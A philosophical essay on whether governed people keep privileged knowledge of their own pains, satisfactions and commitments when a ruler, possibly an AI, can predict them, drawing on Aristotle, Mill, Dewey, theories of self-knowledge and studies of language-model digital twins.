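# Privileged access of the governed to their own experiences and values

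## The claim that people know their own lives better than their rulers do

Philosophers say that a person has privileged access to her own mind, meaning that she is better placed than anyone else to know what she feels, believes and wants, or that she knows it in a way open only to her. The idea belongs mostly to the theory of knowledge, but in political thought it supports the claim that people know something about their own lives that their ruler doesn't, so a ruler who wants to govern them well has to listen to them.

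If the governed know something about themselves that even a very capable ruler doesn't, their objections can correct the ruler's mistakes. Even if they don't, there may be other reasons to listen to them, such as a right to a say in how one is ruled, which doesn't depend on special knowledge. But the argument from knowledge gives even a ruler who recognises no such right a reason to listen, provided the ruler wants to do the job well.

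For most of history the question had little practical importance, because rulers didn't know their subjects very well. That is changing. iHub's *Do algorithms know better?* (2024), a research project at Radboud University in the Netherlands, starts from the observation that algorithms reveal more and more about what people want or plan to do, which challenges the liberal idea that individuals know best. The extreme case would be a superintelligent AI that predicts what each person will do and say better than that person can.

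### What the governed know, and what the expert knows

An early version of the claim appears in Aristotle's *Politics*, in reply to an objection against letting ordinary citizens elect magistrates and call them to account. The objection is that it takes a physician to judge a physician. People who know geometry choose a geometer well, and people who can steer choose a pilot well, so by the same reasoning amateurs should not choose or audit officials.

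Aristotle gives two answers that are easily confused. The first is that many ordinary people, each with some share of virtue and prudence, may together judge better than a few good men, much as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner that one person pays for. This doesn't require any of them to know their own lives particularly well. The second, which doesn't depend on numbers, is that some arts make things that people outside the art can judge, even better than the maker can. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

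Aristotle's users know how well a thing works in use. The builder still knows how to build, and Aristotle never suggests that the master of the house could say which beam to move. Users mostly know more because they use the thing, and in principle somebody else could learn the same way. A pilot judges a rudder by steering with it, and a carpenter who went to sea for a year would presumably learn most of what the pilot knows. Only the guest at the feast comes close to having private knowledge, since a dish that the cook thinks perfect may still taste bad to the guest.

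In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that even the most ordinary person has immeasurably better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has, and cares more than anyone else how their life goes. Society has only general presumptions to work with. These may be false, and even when they are true, outsiders may well misapply them because they see the person's case only from the outside. Mill accepts that outsiders may have learned from long experience what tends to ruin people, and that they may warn someone or even press unwanted advice on them. He thinks the majority is more often right than wrong about duties to others, but that each person is the final judge of conduct that concerns only themselves.

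Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private life was that the public, when it interferes, will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. This argument holds only as long as such mistakes are likely, and a ruler with much better information would make them less likely.

Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill turned from private conduct to politics. He argued that rulers overlook the interests of people who have no voice, even when they mean well. His example was the British Parliament, which in effect excluded the working classes. He believed its members sincerely wished to help workers and made real sacrifices for them, yet hardly any of them ever looked at a question such as strikes with the eyes of a working man. Mill thought the workers' view, which Parliament ignored, was sometimes quite as near the truth as Parliament's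 own, though he did not claim it was nearer in general. So the excluded know how a policy looks and feels from where they are, but the people in power may still be right more often about its effects.

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the claim its best-known image. Sceptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann had argued that modern societies were too complicated for ordinary citizens to steer. Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, answered that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. In his account, experts find out facts, and the public judges what the facts mean for its common concerns. Ólafsson (2017), in *Skilled Rhetoricians, Experts, Intellectuals and Inventors*, quotes another remark in which Dewey gives the layman a larger share. It says that the physician knows a lot about health but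 doesn't know when or why health is really a good to the patient. For example, a farmer may reasonably prefer a bad knee to missing the harvest, and a surgeon can't learn this from medical knowledge alone.

Dewey also argues that experts who harden into a separate class are "shut off from knowledge of the needs" they serve. But he claims less for the lone individual than his shoe analogy suggests. He thinks much of the value of voting lies in the discussion that has to come before it, which uncovers needs and common interests that people had grasped only in a confused way. On this view, the governed know some of their needs only after they have argued about them with each other.

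### A ruler that can see inside

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that rulers can't directly experience the lives of the people they govern. The builder doesn't live in the house, members of Parliament don't work in the mill, and the shoemaker can't feel the wearer's foot. This was a safe assumption about any ruler that Aristotle, Mill or Dewey could have met.

Mill came closest to dropping this claim. *Considerations* takes seriously the common saying that a good despot would be the best government. Mill points out that such a despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, with detailed and correct information about every branch of administration in every district. He then grants even this for the sake of argument and still rejects despotism, because people who decide nothing for themselves lose the habit of thinking and acting. That may well be right, but it isn't an argument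 about what the subjects know. Mill does not say there that the all-seeing monarch would still need them to point out its mistakes. The knowledge he grants the monarch is also about offices and districts, not about what is in people's minds.

Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*, finds the same gap in the argument about the shoe. If participation is valuable as a means of finding out people's interests, there could in principle be another way to find them out. Festenstein doesn't think this defeats Dewey's case, because Dewey had further arguments. One is that hierarchy distorts what everyone in it can know, including the privileged, who come to believe whatever justifies their privilege. Another is that inquiry succeeds only where people can challenge any assumption. A third rests on an ideal of self-development through shared self-government, so it doesn't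 depend on access to people's interests. The points about hierarchy and challenge are good reasons to distrust a ruler that merely says it knows best, but it is less clear how far they apply to a ruler whose forecasts about people keep coming true.

Suppose the other way of finding out exists. The ruler knows on Tuesday what a woman will complain about on Friday, down to her choice of words, and predicts this better than she can. The ruler then seems to learn nothing new from her complaint on Friday.

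No existing system can do this across a person's life, but some can do parts of it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey, with 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70%. The interviews therefore added about fifteen points, but they consisted of people talking about themselves, so the better predictions still depended on self-report.

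Predicting what people say in conversation looks much harder. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model predict 1,768 interview answers from 188 people, using what each person had said earlier in the interview. A second model graded each prediction from 0 to 1, where one third means the right general direction with the core content missing or different. Average scores ran from about 0.25, when the predictor had only a short sketch of the person's traits, to 0.32, just short of the "right general direction" mark, when it had the conversation up to the question. Qin and colleagues used a fast model with minimal reasoning and didn't measure how closely people would have repeated their own answers, so the scores are little guide to how accurate such predictions could become. But filling in someone's survey is clearly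 a different task from composing her objection for her, and a ruler who can predict everything people would say remains hypothetical.

Some philosophers would resist the supposition at another point, by denying that even good prediction gives the ruler the knowledge that matters. *Better than they know themselves?* concedes that algorithms' knowledge of people can outperform people's knowledge of themselves, but argues that it remains foreign to their subjectivity. *Listening to algorithms* (2024) begins with the sense that it is out of place to hand the inquiry into one's own mind to an AI. It compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law, where a person also feels entitled to be an exception to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence. That feeling doesn't make the person an exception, and the paper answers that a person's authority about her own mind comes from her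 agency, because some of her attitudes are hers to form. This is plausible for intentions, but it is much harder to see how it would apply to sensations such as a backache, which people don't form.

### The relocated resident

In a hypothetical town on a river that floods every few years, the ruler, which can predict the townspeople's behavior to any desired accuracy, moves them all to new housing on higher ground. A few weeks later, one resident objects that the new rooms make her back hurt, that she is not content there, and that she intends to keep her family's workshop by the river. The ruler had predicted all three statements before ordering the move, and it went ahead because it expected the next flood to drown people.

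The ruler predicted that she would say her back hurt, but this doesn't show that it foresaw her pain. It may have reasoned from what hard floors would do to her spine, in which case it did. But it could have made the same prediction, just as accurately, because it knew that people forced to move tend to complain about their backs.

Whether she or the ruler knows her better depends on the statement, because her statements concern different kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) points out that some of the main theories of self-knowledge mainly explain how people know what they are currently experiencing, while others deal only with attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. Pluralists conclude that people know different states of mind by different methods. Not everyone accepts pluralism, which has the drawback of giving up a single explanation of what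 looks like a single phenomenon. But whether or not pluralism is true, the ruler's challenge affects each of her statements differently.

Many philosophers hold that pain is just as it seems to the person feeling it, so if her back seems to her to hurt, it does. The ruler may discover that she is wrong about the height of her ceiling, but on this view it can't discover in the same way that she is wrong about her pain. Brain scans don't obviously help, because researchers rely on people's reports to learn which brain activity goes with pain. But she also says that the rooms cause her pain, and the ruler may easily know better about that. Likewise, Dewey's wearer knows that the shoe pinches and where, but may have no idea why.

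Satisfaction is a favourable judgement of one's life, or of some part of it, that covers more than the present moment. To say that she isn't content, the resident has to weigh dry floors against scattered neighbours and compare both with the old house as she remembers it. She might answer differently after a year, or on a sunny morning. Mistakes seem possible here in a way that they don't with pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the related example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes that she distrusts her because her therapist told her so. The resident could similarly talk herself into discontent if everyone on the new estate kept calling it soulless. But Kate's therapist misread her first, so the example also shows that outsiders can be wrong about a person's attitudes.

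Commitment, by contrast, is an attitude, such as an intention or a value, that a person holds for reasons and holds herself to. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls beliefs and intentions "active states of normative commitment". The resident forms her intention to keep the workshop by thinking about its tools, customers and water, and when she states that intention, she doesn't seem to be reporting something she noticed in herself, as she would a backache. Even if the ruler correctly predicts that she will give the workshop up within two years, its forecast doesn't contradict what she said, because people can sincerely mean to do what they later abandon.

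So the ruler could know more than the resident about how content she will be next year, but no more than she does about whether her back hurts this morning. When it forecasts the fate of the workshop, it could be answering a different question from the one she was answering. The remedies also differ. A new floor might end the backache and time might end the discontent, but the dispute over the workshop ends only when she changes her mind or the ruler changes its plan.

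## What privileged access and first-person authority mean

When the resident says that her back hurts, most people would believe her and would find it odd to ask how she knows. Philosophers disagree about what makes such statements special, and they use "privileged access" for several different claims. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and better prediction would cast doubt on only some of them.

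### Separating the claims

In *Knowing What I Want*, Alex Byrne says that the familiar idea of privileged access "needs untwining". One part concerns how well placed a person is to know her own mind, and another concerns the method she uses. Byrne gives the example of an itch in *Introspection and Evidence*. However I find out that I feel one, I can't find out about yours in the same way. I have to look at your behaviour or your insect bites, or ask you. But a method that only one person can use need not be a good one. If only the landlord has the key to a dark cellar, he has exclusive access to what is in it but may still know very little about it.

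The strongest claim about people's knowledge of their own minds is infallibility, which means that they can't be wrong about being in a given mental state. Descartes thought that even a demon able to deceive him about the whole external world couldn't make him wrong about seeming to see light or feel warmth. Kate, the patient who trusts her mother but believes her therapist's mistaken view that she doesn't, shows that people aren't infallible about everything in their minds. Defenders can reply that Kate relied on what her therapist told her. They restrict the claim to introspection, meaning whatever people ordinarily do to tell what is going on in their own minds.

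Few people still defend even that restricted claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* describes a case from the philosopher Paul Churchland in which interrogators press a hot iron briefly against a spy's back nineteen times, then secretly use an ice cube instead. Churchland thinks the spy, who expects pain, will at first mistakenly believe that he feels it. One could answer that the expectation made him really feel pain for a moment, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which happened.

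The spy's case also shows why infallibility differs from incorrigibility. A report is incorrigible if no accepted procedure allows others to overrule it. The spy could be wrong about his pain even if nobody could correct him. Incorrigibility depends partly on what other people can find out, so a ruler could end it with new instruments that people came to accept, even though people would be no more prone to error than before.

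A mental state is self-intimating if being in it is enough for knowing that one is in it. Self-intimation would rule out gaps in self-knowledge, whereas infallibility would rule out false beliefs about one's own mind. Kate has such a gap, since she trusts her mother and doesn't know it. The philosopher David Armstrong gave the example of a truck driver who "comes to" after a long stretch of night driving and realises that he has been steering without any awareness of what he was doing. Roderick Chisholm limited the claim to conscious states that a person is reflecting on, so the driver is not a counterexample to his version. But without the unrestricted claim, a ruler can't conclude from the townspeople's silence that they are content, because they may be unhappy in a way that none of them has noticed.

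According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (November 2026 revision), perhaps the most widely accepted view is that self-knowledge may fall short of certainty but is more secure than other empirical knowledge, such as what people learn by looking around them. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, discusses a hard case for this view, in which a woman looks at a red playing card in front of her and says that a point at the edge of her vision is also red. She is right about the card. But people can't make out colours at the edge of their vision, as anyone can check by staring ahead while a friend slowly brings a card in from the side. So she knows the colour of the card better than she knows her own visual experience.

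Greater security in this sense means that the resident knows her own mind better than she knows other things, so it also has little to do with the ruler. She might know her mood better than she knows the height of her ceiling, while the ruler knows both better than she does. To be better placed than anyone else, she has to know her own mind better than the ruler does, and a ruler who predicts well enough could know it at least as well as she does.

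First-person authority is the presumption of truth that others owe to a person's avowals, which are sincere present-tense statements of her own state, such as "I am in pain" or "I intend to stay". It is not a kind of knowledge. Winokur adds the conditions that the speaker understands her words, hasn't made a slip of the tongue and is thinking clearly. The presumption applies even to avowals made without an audience. In one of Winokur's examples, the singer Justin Bieber writes in his diary that he is angry because an incredible song of his is selling badly. A reader may doubt that the song is incredible, but can't so easily doubt the anger. People can owe this presumption without granting it, as when a ruler ignores someone's avowals.

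Kate's friends would ordinarily believe her if she told them that she distrusted her mother. They would be wrong, but not unreasonable. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer compared this trust to the trust people place in an eyewitness. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *First Person Authority* (1984), objects that an eyewitness who is often wrong loses that trust, whereas a person never loses her special claim to be right about her own attitudes, even when others show that she was wrong this time. Davidson's claim seems too strong for Kate while she is under her therapist's influence. Still, people don't normally have to earn this trust with a record of describing themselves accurately. If they did, the ruler could earn more of it by building a better record of describing them.

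Some philosophers, drawing on Wittgenstein, think the presumption is only a rule of language. On their view, if someone says she believes it is raining and you answer "no, you don't", you have misunderstood how such statements work, and better evidence about her brain wouldn't affect the rule. But rules of language change, and people who lived for generations with an accurate mind-reader might well adopt a different one.

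### Where the privilege might come from

How a much better predictor would affect privileged access depends on where the privilege comes from. John Locke thought that people know their own minds by something very like a sense. Armstrong developed this idea in *Introspection*, a chapter of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), which treats introspection as the brain scanning itself. On his account, a mental state causes a person to believe that she is in it, much as a bush in front of her causes her to believe that there is a bush. The belief is distinct from the state, so it can be wrong. Someone who is afraid may believe that he is angry. Armstrong also says that it is "only an empirical fact" that people are directly aware of no mind but their own. He thinks that direct awareness of another person's mind is conceivable, and that this is what people often mean by telepathy.

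On this view the resident has privileged access only because of how she happens to be wired, and a ruler with the right connection could share it. Armstrong also explains why people so rarely catch introspection in a mistake. When someone misjudges what she sees, others can look at the same thing and correct her, but no two people introspect the same state. He expected that a far more advanced science of the brain could expose some introspections as illusions. So people may be confident in their self-reports partly because nobody else can check them, and the ruler could. A ruler that only forecast behaviour wouldn't be scanning anything. But Armstrong defines a mental state as a state apt to bring about certain behaviour, so a ruler that had worked out the inner causes of what people do would know their mental states, even if only by inference.

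Gilbert Ryle went further and denied that people have any special way of knowing their own minds. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that John Doe finds out about John Doe in the same ways, in principle, as he finds out about Richard Roe. Doe just has more evidence about himself, because he is always there when he acts and can listen to his own silent monologues. Ryle compared this to the way a man's conversation surprises his wife less than it did when she was his fiancée. On this view, a ruler that had observed the resident more thoroughly than she had observed herself would know her better than she did, and her objection would count for no more than a close friend's opinion of her.

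This theory is the most favorable to the ruler, but it is hard to believe. Davidson replies that people seldom need to observe what they say or do to find out what they believe. The resident also doesn't need to notice that she is wincing to learn that her back hurts.

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, noticed that people often answer questions about their minds without looking into their minds at all. If someone asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, exactly as you would if the question were whether there will be one. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review of Byrne's book on the subject, quotes Evans's general version: to find out whether I believe something, I use whatever procedure I have for finding out whether it is true. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because one looks through the belief to what it is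 about. Byrne turned it into a rule of inference, where *p* stands for any statement:

> *p*
> so, I believe that *p*

Nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, so whoever follows the rule reaches a true conclusion about herself even when *p* is false. Suppose the resident wrongly decides that the river won't flood this winter, and concludes that she believes it won't. Her conclusion about what she believes is still true. The inference looks terrible because any given person is unaware of many facts, and for that reason it does fail when applied to someone else. If the ruler reasoned "the river will flood, so she believes that it will", the conclusion would often be wrong.

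A better predictor wouldn't stop the rule from working, but the rule may have other limits. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering a question may lead a person to form a new belief instead of discovering one she already had. The resident may never have made up her mind about the river, or may have vaguely assumed that it would stay low. After thinking about rainfall for an hour, she has a view and reports it correctly, but the ruler may know better than she does what she believed beforehand. Byrne applies the method to every kind of mental state, but critics doubt that it works for desires or for intentions, such as the resident's plan for her workshop.

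Sydney Shoemaker, another American philosopher, thought the inner-sense theory had to be wrong. According to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004), he attacked two assumptions: that mental states cause people's beliefs about them, and that the states can exist without anyone knowing of them. *Introspection and Distinctness* similarly describes his quarrel with Armstrong as being over whether a person's belief about her mental state is distinct from that state. Shoemaker argued that if the two are distinct, a perfectly rational person could be "self-blind", or unable to recognise her own mental states in the ordinary first-person way.

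Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) go through Shoemaker's argument about George, a man who is self-blind but rational. George is rational enough to see that there is something wrong with saying things like "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", so he won't reveal his self-blindness by saying them. Shoemaker argues that George wouldn't reveal it in other ways either. If George acts in every respect like a man who knows his own beliefs, there seems to be no good reason to insist that he doesn't know them. Shoemaker concludes that, for a rational person with the relevant concepts, believing something consists partly in believing that she believes it.

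*Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) replies that Shoemaker's argument confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. Even if every rational person knows her own beliefs, she might know them through an inner sense. In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett examines several arguments that start from the oddity of sentences like George's and conclude that rationality requires knowing one's own beliefs, and finds that none succeeds. Actual people are also only moderately rational, so what holds for George may not hold for the resident. But if Shoemaker is right, no progress in prediction could stop the resident from knowing her own beliefs, because knowing them is part of having them, though the ruler could come to know them as well.

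Davidson starts from speech. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and he and his listener both know that he holds the sentence true. Anyone who also knows what he means by it knows what he believes. The listener has to work out the meaning from clues, such as his other words, his education and what is going on around them, and may get it wrong. Davidson himself doesn't interpret his own words this way. To explain why, he imagines two people with unrelated languages who have to learn to communicate. The listener can go only by the pattern of the speaker's sounds and actions and by the events around them. If the speaker uses his sounds consistently, they generally mean what he intends, and if he doesn't, there is nothing to interpret. Either way, it makes no sense to wonder whether he is generally wrong about his own meaning.

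A speaker can always say what his sentence means by repeating it, but *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* shows that this doesn't guarantee he knows what it means. Someone who knows no Spanish can truthfully say "by 'Está lloviendo' I mean está lloviendo" and still have no idea that the sentence is about rain.

The ruler is in the position of an extremely good listener. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* quotes Davidson as saying that what a "fully informed interpreter" could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn about them. *Davidson and the Evidence for Semantics* (2012) argues that first-person authority supplies no independent objection to relying on such an interpreter. It accepts, though, that a different objection, about evidence that fits more than one interpretation, would give grounds for thinking that an accurate self-report could conflict with the interpreter's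 account. If Davidson is right, the resident has no private beliefs that such a ruler would be bound to miss. But to understand her at all, the ruler has to presume that she mostly knows what she means. It can overrule her on particular points, because Davidson allows that other people's evidence can overturn what someone says about herself, but if it treated her as wrong about everything, it would no longer know what her words meant. If it only predicted the sounds she would make, without interpreting them, it wouldn't yet have any view about what she believed. Davidson deliberately left sensations out of his argument, so none of this protects her report of backache.

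Expressivism treats avowals as similar to winces and groans. Someone in pain says "I'm in pain" directly from the pain, without first judging from evidence that she is in pain. In a crude version that some attribute to Wittgenstein, avowals, like "ouch", are neither true nor false. The philosopher Dorit Bar-On, who defends the best-known current version, holds that avowals can be true or false, and that listeners rightly presume them true because they come directly from the states they describe. Winokur defends a similar theory, in which avowals have authority because they display the speaker's state, whether or not she also has special knowledge of it.

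The ruler can predict that the resident will groan on Friday and describe her pain in detail, but only she can express that pain by groaning. If the expressivists are right, she would keep her authority however well the ruler predicted her, because it never depended on her knowing more than others do. But their theory fits some of her statements better than others. She might say "My back hurts" without thinking as she stands up, while "I'm not content here" sounds like a conclusion she reached after reflection, and she could have reasoned badly.

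| Theory | Source of the privilege | Effect of a far better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | Each brain scans only itself | The privilege ends if the ruler can scan her too, or can infer her states more accurately |
| Ryle's self-observation | People observe themselves more than others do | The ruler knows her better once it has observed more |
| Transparency | A rule that gives reliable answers only about oneself | The rule still works, but the ruler may know better what she believed before anyone asked |
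| Shoemaker's theory | For a rational person, having a belief includes knowing of it | She keeps her knowledge, and the ruler can have it too |
| Argument from interpretation | Speakers must mostly know what they mean | The ruler can correct some of her statements but not most of them |
| Expressivism | An avowal comes directly from the state it describes | Her authority survives, because the ruler can't express her state for her |

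### Different states, different ways of knowing

These theories conflict less than they seem to, because they don't all explain the same thing. Davidson's argument leaves out pain, which is the expressivists' favourite example, and Evans's question about a world war concerns a belief. Acquaintance theory, which says people are directly aware of their experiences, suits knowledge of a backache. Agency-based theories trace self-knowledge to people's capacity to make up their own minds, so they suit knowledge of a plan to keep a workshop.

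Pluralists can point to this variety, and the different ways of knowing might still all rest on a single more basic one. Winokur takes seriously a similar pluralism about authority, on which avowals of different states may deserve belief for different reasons or to different degrees. For example, thinking "I am thinking that the sky is blue" makes it true, but thinking "I want to eat cookies" doesn't give anyone a desire for cookies.

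The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by the philosopher Maja Spener, who distinguishes between attending to an experience, being passively aware of it and remembering it afterwards. Each has strengths and weaknesses, so Spener thinks philosophers should judge the reliability of introspection case by case. The resident can attend to her backache while she has it. To judge that she was happier by the river, she also has to remember the old house, and the ruler could have years of records from that house to compare with her memory. Those records might show that she complained every winter, but they wouldn't show whether her back hurts now or whether she intends to keep the workshop. Even someone who rejects pluralism has a reason to judge her three statements separately, because a single method can be reliable about some states and unreliable about others.

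## Does a report that can be predicted carry any information?

Even if the resident has as much authority over her own mind as the most generous theory allows, the ruler may have no use for what she says. If it predicted her complaint, hearing the complaint doesn't change what it believes about her. According to the redundancy argument, her report therefore gives the ruler no information.

### The argument step by step

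1. From the data it already has, the ruler can predict exactly what the resident will report.
2. If someone is already certain that a piece of evidence will arrive, its arrival can't change a rational estimate.
3. So her report doesn't change the ruler's estimate of how she is.
4. A report that doesn't change a listener's estimate gives that listener no information.
5. So her report gives the ruler no information.

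The fourth step is close to a definition, and the third and fifth follow from the steps before them. The second is a basic fact about probability. For example, someone who reasons properly and is certain that tomorrow's newspaper will report a rise in rents has already taken the rise into account. That leaves the first step, a claim about how good predictors are or could become.

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, gives a precise version. Let *S* be the resident's state, *R* her report and *X* everything the ruler already knows. The ruler's remaining uncertainty about what she will say is the entropy H(*R*|*X*), which comes in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and something the ruler is certain of has an entropy of zero. The information that her report adds about her state, for a ruler that already has *X*, is

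> I(*S*;*R*|*X*) = H(*R*|*X*) − H(*R*|*S*,*X*)

The last term is the uncertainty about her report that would remain even if the ruler knew her state, since she might misspeak or misjudge how she is. It can't be negative, so the information in her report can't exceed H(*R*|*X*). If *X* determines *R*, then H(*R*|*X*) is zero and her report adds no information.

A ruler that could have predicted a complaint from its files, but never did, learns from the complaint like anyone else, because it hasn't worked out everything its data imply. Similarly, most people who know two large numbers still learn something when they hear the product, even though the numbers determine it.

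For the argument to work, the ruler has to know what she will say, but not whether it is true. It can be certain what she will say about her back and still be quite unsure whether she is right.

### The 30% example

Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 30% chance that the move is harming the resident. The resident's report is right 90% of the time whether or not the move is harming her, so she reports harm in 90% of the cases where there is harm and in 10% of the cases where there is none.

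Among 1,000 residents in her position, the move would harm 300, and 270 of those would say so. It would not harm the other 700, but 70 of them would say that it did. So 340 people would report harm, and 270 of them, or about 79%, would be right. If the ruler hears "I am harmed", it should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that she is harmed from 30% to about 79%. If it hears "I am not harmed", it should lower that estimate to about 5%. On average, her answer removes roughly half of the ruler's uncertainty about whether the move is harming her (0.46 of 0.88 bits).

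Suppose the ruler already knew that she would say "I am harmed". Her saying it then doesn't change the estimate, as the redundancy argument claims. But the estimate should already have risen from 30% to 79% when the ruler became certain of what she would say. A ruler that is sure she will report harm, and still puts the chance of harm at 30%, has never counted her report as evidence.

But the right estimate depends on why she will say it. Suppose the ruler can predict her words because a neighbour is collecting signatures for a letter of complaint, and she signs whatever he brings her. She would then report harm whether or not she had suffered any, so the ruler can reasonably stay at 30%. A similar problem arises, to a lesser degree, if the ruler expects a complaint about her back only because people forced to move tend to complain about their backs.

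But to discount her report in this way, the ruler needs evidence that she would say the same thing whatever her state. Being able to predict her report isn't evidence of that. Someone who knows the weather well can predict what an outdoor thermometer will read because the thermometer is accurate. People may be predictable for the same reason. If the ruler knows that the floors are hard and that hard floors hurt her, it can predict that she will say they hurt.

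### Relying on a predicted word

The argument shows that hearing the resident's report may be superfluous, but not that the report lacks authority. A ruler that reaches 79% by predicting her report is still relying on it. Similarly, a doctor who has already seen a blood test on a screen learns nothing from the patient's printout, but the diagnosis still rests on the test. If the resident's reports were right only half the time, the ruler's estimate would stay at 30% whatever she said or was going to say. The rise to 79% comes entirely from the accuracy of her reports about herself.

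First-person authority therefore applies to a predicted statement about as well as to a spoken one. "I knew you would say that" is a poor reply to an objection, because if the ruler did know, it already had that evidence against the move when it ordered it. The ruler in the example may well have considered the evidence and decided that a bad back was a lesser harm than a drowned family. That would be a reply to her objection whether or not the ruler had foreseen it.

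A ruler that can predict what she will say has usually learned to do so partly from what she has said before. If she has complained every month for a year, the thirteenth complaint may be redundant, but only because the ruler listened to the first twelve. The same is true of predictions from instruments that researchers had to calibrate against people's reports. A ruler that stopped listening to everyone would be relying on answers that got older every year. It would also lose the most direct way to find out that its predictions of what people say had started to go wrong.

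### How well language models predict particular people

An entropy of exactly zero is a limiting case. If the ruler is 95% sure how she will answer a yes-or-no question, the entropy of her answer is about 0.29 bits, so the ruler can still learn something from it, especially in the one case in twenty when she gives the answer it didn't expect. Researchers have begun to use digital twins to measure how far existing predictors are from the limit. A digital twin here is a language model that uses data about one particular person to predict that person's answers.

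The best-known test comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the experiment, 1,052 Americans gave two-hour interviews and completed an opinion survey, a personality questionnaire and five economic games with real money at stake. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their own answers were. On the survey, they gave the same answer to the same question 79.5% of the time, a measure called test-retest consistency.

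*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, twins built from interviews and survey answers reached 86% of people's own consistency on the opinion survey, 80% on personality and only 66% on the games. Park and colleagues have since rerun the predictions with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, but not the answer it had to predict, the model matched the person 72.8% of the time.

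The twins' accuracy was about 92% of people's own consistency, which was 79.5%. That ratio makes the twins look closer to the limit than they were, because a guesser who knew nothing about the person and always picked the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The twins covered about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency. This is still impressive, and it can't come from demographic stereotypes alone, since twins that knew only demographic facts scored 60.4%, hardly better than the guesser.

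Some of the model's success came from people more or less stating the answers in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too much with interview questions. Even so, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions that she studies full time probably has no supervisor at work.

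In the economic games, giving the twins more information about people didn't improve their predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people repeating the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins' predictions were closer than people's actual choices to what would maximise earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without capturing how those values affect behaviour when money is at stake.

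*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. It asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins built from these answers then predicted how the same people had responded in a series of classic experiments on judgement, and which products they had said they would buy at various prices. The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions a second time and 59.2% for random guessing. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that predicts 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 still gets 83%.

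When scoring gives partial credit, a predictor can do well by always guessing near the middle of what people say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this by predicting each person's answer to a question as the average of the other participants' answers. In the paper's reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 scoring, this method got 75.6%, while the twins, which had data about each person, got 72.7%.

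Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had already found signs of this. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. Twins with the full record scored 0.748 out of 1, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question.

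### Knowing the average without knowing the person

A predictor can match a population's average response and still be almost useless for predicting how its members differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed twelve of the Twin-2K-500 experiments with this in mind. One of them tests whether people become more willing to take a risk when the options are described as losses instead of gains. The loss description increased people's willingness by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' by 0.94. But among people who had read the same description, the correlation between the twin's answer and the person's was 0.003, so the twins gave practically no indication of who was more willing to take the risk than others.

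This was one of the worst cases, but across all twelve experiments the median correlation was only 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether twins could replace some of the human participants in a study. They calculated that even in the best of the twelve experiments, under ideal conditions, the twins could reduce the variance of an estimate by less than 7%.

In the example, a ruler could use its experience with earlier relocations to predict exactly how many of the 1,000 residents will report harm (340) and still not know which ones. A resident's report would then raise its estimate of the probability that she is harmed from 30% to 79%, just as it would have without the prediction. The total may be enough for the ruler to decide whether to build the new estate, but not whether she should live there.

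Better models don't automatically solve this. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy was about the same as before, ranging from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations across people on single questions were below 0.30. However, none of these models was among the strongest now available.

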